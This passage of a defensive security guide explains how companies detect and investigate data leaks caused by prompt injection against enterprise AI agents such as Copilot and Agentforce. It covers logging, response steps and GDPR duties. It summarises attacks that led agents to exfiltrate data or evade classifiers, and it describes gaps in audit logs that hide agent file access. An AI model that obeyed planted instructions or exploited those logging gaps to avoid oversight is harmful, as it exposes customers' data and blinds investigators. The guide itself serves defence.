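Security monitoring often looks for unauthorised actions, so it can miss a misled agent, whose queries are authorised. Unusual volume is another common warning sign. TechInformed reports that Microsoft's 2026 guide to investigating Copilot treats more than 50 Copilot events by one user in an hour as worth checking, although heavy users and automated tasks can also reach that number. A single misled summary would produce far fewer events.

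The company's network logs may not show anything suspicious either. In ReLeak, one route ran through Bing, which most companies trust. Scoop's *Why Executives Must Rethink AI Risk Management* describes ShadowLeak, a ChatGPT flaw that OpenAI has since fixed. It let data leave from OpenAI's servers, so a customer monitoring its own connections would not have seen the leak.

The planted text may not stand out either. One of Proofpoint's sample PDFs passed every scanner on VirusTotal, a service that checks files with many antivirus products, because it contained nothing malicious except the text. Searching for suspicious phrases can produce many false positives. Most of the matches in Google's early searches were harmless, and many came from articles about prompt injection. A company's own security team probably sends emails that would match too.

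Microsoft's audit records include a flag for each item in which Copilot detected an injection. The flag is useful when present, but an email without it may still contain an injection, since EchoLeak got past Microsoft's classifier. According to Microsoft's guide, a similar flag for jailbreaks is only a potential signal of an attack, not confirmation of one.

A more promising method is to compare what the agent did with what the employee asked for. At the example company, a request for the morning summary should not cause the agent to email a new address or open the accounts of customers who sent no enquiry. Ordinary code can check for both without judging any text. The company could also create a record for an invented customer that no normal task needs, and investigate whenever an agent retrieves it.

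### What to record

To reconstruct a leak, an investigator needs the text the agent retrieved and who wrote it, every tool call with its arguments, the agent's output, and any URLs that software loaded because of that output. The main products record some of this in different places.

Microsoft logs Copilot use automatically if the customer has auditing switched on. The log records the user, the time and the files, emails or other items Copilot used, but not the full text of prompts and answers. *Collecting Microsoft 365 Copilot Data with Microsoft Purview eDiscovery* (davidrobbins, 2026) explains that prompts are in a hidden folder in the user's mailbox. Investigators can retrieve them with eDiscovery, Microsoft's tool for finding and exporting evidence.

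Salesforce's event monitoring for Agentforce shows the records and fields an agent retrieves and the actions it takes. APMdigest describes a separate session trace that stores users' inputs, the agent's answers, its reasoning steps and the results of safety checks.

| Evidence | Question it answers | Microsoft 365 Copilot | Agentforce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieved text and its author | Where did the command come from? | The log identifies each item, and the investigator must open it to read the text | Event monitoring identifies the records and fields |
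| Tool calls and their arguments | What did the agent do? | The log lists the items used, the action on each and the plugins available | Event monitoring lists actions, and the session trace adds reasoning steps |
| Output | What data did the answer contain? | The text is outside the audit log | The session trace stores it |
| Addresses loaded | Where did the data go? | The company's web and DNS logs, or Microsoft's if its servers made the request | The company's web and DNS logs, or those of a connected service such as Slack |

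A company that builds its own agent should save a copy of everything the agent reads at the time it reads it, because a reference to a record is not enough if someone can change the record later. One of the calendar invitations that Proofpoint found contained an instruction for the agent to delete the planted text once it had finished. The archive will contain both confidential data and planted text, so few people should have access to it and no other agent should read it without safeguards.

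The less detailed a company's logs are, the larger the leak it has to assume. Suppose a salesperson with 300 customers has an agent summarize the records of eight of them, and planted text makes the agent email three of those customers' records to an outsider. If the company kept the email, it can identify the three customers. If it kept only the list of records retrieved for the summary, it has to assume that all eight customers' records leaked. If it kept neither, it cannot rule out a leak of all 300.

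Microsoft's guide also warns about agents that people can use without signing in. Their logs may record what happened but not who asked for it.

### Gaps in Microsoft's logs

Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You* describes how Copilot could summarise a file without its audit log showing that it had opened the file. This happened when the answer did not link to the file, which could occur by chance or be caused deliberately by a dishonest employee.

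Pistachio, a security training firm, reported the fault in Copilot's audit records in July 2025, and Microsoft scheduled the full repair for 17 August. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025), which drew on Pistachio's account, reported that Microsoft had fixed the records. Pistachio later learned that Zenity's Michael Bargury had disclosed the same fault a year earlier. Logs from before the repair may still be missing entries, so an investigator should not take them as proof that Copilot did not access a file.

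Datadog Security Labs' *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026) reports that Copilot Studio failed to log some administrative changes to agents. Microsoft fixed the logging in October 2025, but in later tests two of the four kinds of event were again missing or inconsistent. In March 2026, Microsoft said it could not reproduce the problem. Until someone confirms a lasting fix, a company can save a copy of each agent's settings every day and investigate any change it did not make.

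Customers can also create gaps. SANS's *What Your M365 Logs Are Not Telling You* (2026) warns that one missing subscription can stop Copilot records from reaching a company's monitoring system, and that nothing in the remaining data reveals the loss. Companies can test for this by asking Copilot about a known test file each day and raising an alarm if the matching record does not arrive. Those that use other vendors' AI products alongside Copilot should check those products' logs too, because Microsoft's audit service charges separately for them and keeps them for 180 days.

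### Responding to a suspected leak

The company should start responding before it is certain that data has leaked, because the agent may read the same planted text again.

1. Suspend the agent's access. An administrator should disable the agent's account or its connections, including any scheduled runs, and do the same for other agents that read the same source. Deleting the agent could destroy settings that the investigation needs.

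2. Preserve the logs. Someone should export the audit records, prompts, answers and network logs before any of them expire. Copilot's memories need special attention because, as Collab365's *Microsoft releases guide for collecting Copilot data in eDiscovery searches* notes, they are outside legal holds, which normally stop people from deleting evidence. Microsoft says its retention policies do not cover them either, and in August 2026 Microsoft (2026) still had a retention feature for memories in development. An administrator who turns off Copilot's enhanced personalisation as a precaution may make matters worse, since Copilot then deletes the details it took from chat history after 30 days. Administrators should export the memories first.

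3. Find and quarantine the record. The investigator can work back from the suspicious action to the items in the agent's context at that moment. The company should move the record out of every agent's reach but keep the original, with its creation time and sender. Staff should not paste the text into another assistant to ask what it means.

4. Search for copies and stored memories. The text may have moved, for instance into an exported spreadsheet or another agent's summary. The attacker may also have sent several versions, so the search should cover other messages from the same source as well as the exact wording. In CoSnitch, instructions in Copilot's memory survived a password change. Microsoft's *Investigate and delete Copilot activity with eDiscovery* explains that administrators cannot delete Copilot content under a hold until they lift the hold, so they should export a copy first and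 reapply the hold afterwards.

5. Determine which data left. Microsoft (2026) recommends establishing who used the AI system and when, then which resources it accessed, and only then interpreting alerts in that light. The investigator can compare the retrieved records with the agent's output and with outgoing emails and web requests. If the vendor's servers may have made the request, the company should ask the vendor to search its logs.

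6. Revoke exposed credentials. Emails and files often contain passwords, access keys and login codes. The company should replace any that the agent retrieved and could have sent out, even if nobody appears to have used them. If it already knows that a working key has leaked, it should replace that key at once instead of waiting for the earlier steps.

The agent should stay offline until the company has closed the route the attack used. The planted text is then worth adding to the company's test cases.

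### When the company must notify a regulator

If the leaked data includes information about people in the European Union, the company will usually have duties under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The regulation covers contacts' names and email addresses, even if the contacts work for business customers. It does not cover a business customer's renewal price as such, but the contract with that customer may require the company to report the leak.

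Article 32 requires security measures appropriate to the risk, taking account of current technology and cost, and specifically mentions regular testing. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about Bulgaria's tax agency that a leak alone does not prove the security was inadequate, but that the organisation holding the data must prove its security was appropriate. The example company would therefore want to be able to produce its inventory, permission settings and test results.

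Under Article 33 of the GDPR, a company must notify its data protection authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of a breach, where feasible, unless the breach is unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk. Under European Data Protection Board guidelines, a company is aware once it is reasonably certain that an incident has compromised personal data. An odd log entry would not usually start the 72-hour period, but the company must investigate it promptly. If an investigator finds at 10 a.m. on Monday that the agent emailed customers' contact details to a stranger, the deadline is 10 a.m. on Thursday.

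The notice must describe what happened, the likely consequences, the response, and roughly how many people and records were involved. The company may send this information in stages, so it should not delay the first notice to get an exact count. If the breach is likely to put people at high risk, Article 34 generally requires the company to tell them too. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed extending the deadline to 96 hours and requiring notice only of high-risk breaches, so companies should check which version is in force.

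Using an agent does not transfer these duties to the agent's maker. The UK's Information Commissioner's Office took this position in an early 2026 report on agentic AI, as did Spain's data protection agency in its guidance.

### Flaws repaired on the vendor's servers

Customers may still need to investigate a leak after a vendor fixes a flaw on its own servers, even though they have nothing to install. Under the GDPR, the customer is normally the controller, which decides how to use the data, and the vendor is the processor, which handles the data on the customer's behalf. A processor that becomes aware of a breach must tell the controller without undue delay. The controller then decides whether to notify the authority and the people affected.

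That duty applies to breaches, and may not cover a flaw that nobody is known to have exploited. Microsoft did not plan to tell customers about the audit fault that Pistachio found. It told Pistachio that it issues CVE numbers when customers need to act, and later that it had rated this flaw "important", not "critical".

Pistachio has the better argument on disclosure. Microsoft's reasoning makes sense for software updates, since administrators have nothing to install once a repair is finished, but it makes less sense for a fault in a log. A customer who had used that log to decide that no breach had occurred would need to reconsider, and could not do so without knowing about the fault.

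Customers are responsible for what they control, such as the agent's permissions, its connected tools and who can write to its sources. The vendor is responsible for its filters, its servers and the logs that only it can see. Customers can use the contract to cover the gap between these responsibilities. GDPR Article 28 already requires the contract to make the processor help with security and breach notification. The customer can also ask the vendor to agree to report any repaired flaw that affected confidentiality or logging, give the dates when it was open, and search its logs for signs that someone used it against that customer. The search matters because a general statement that the vendor knows of no exploitation does not show whether anyone checked that customer's logs.
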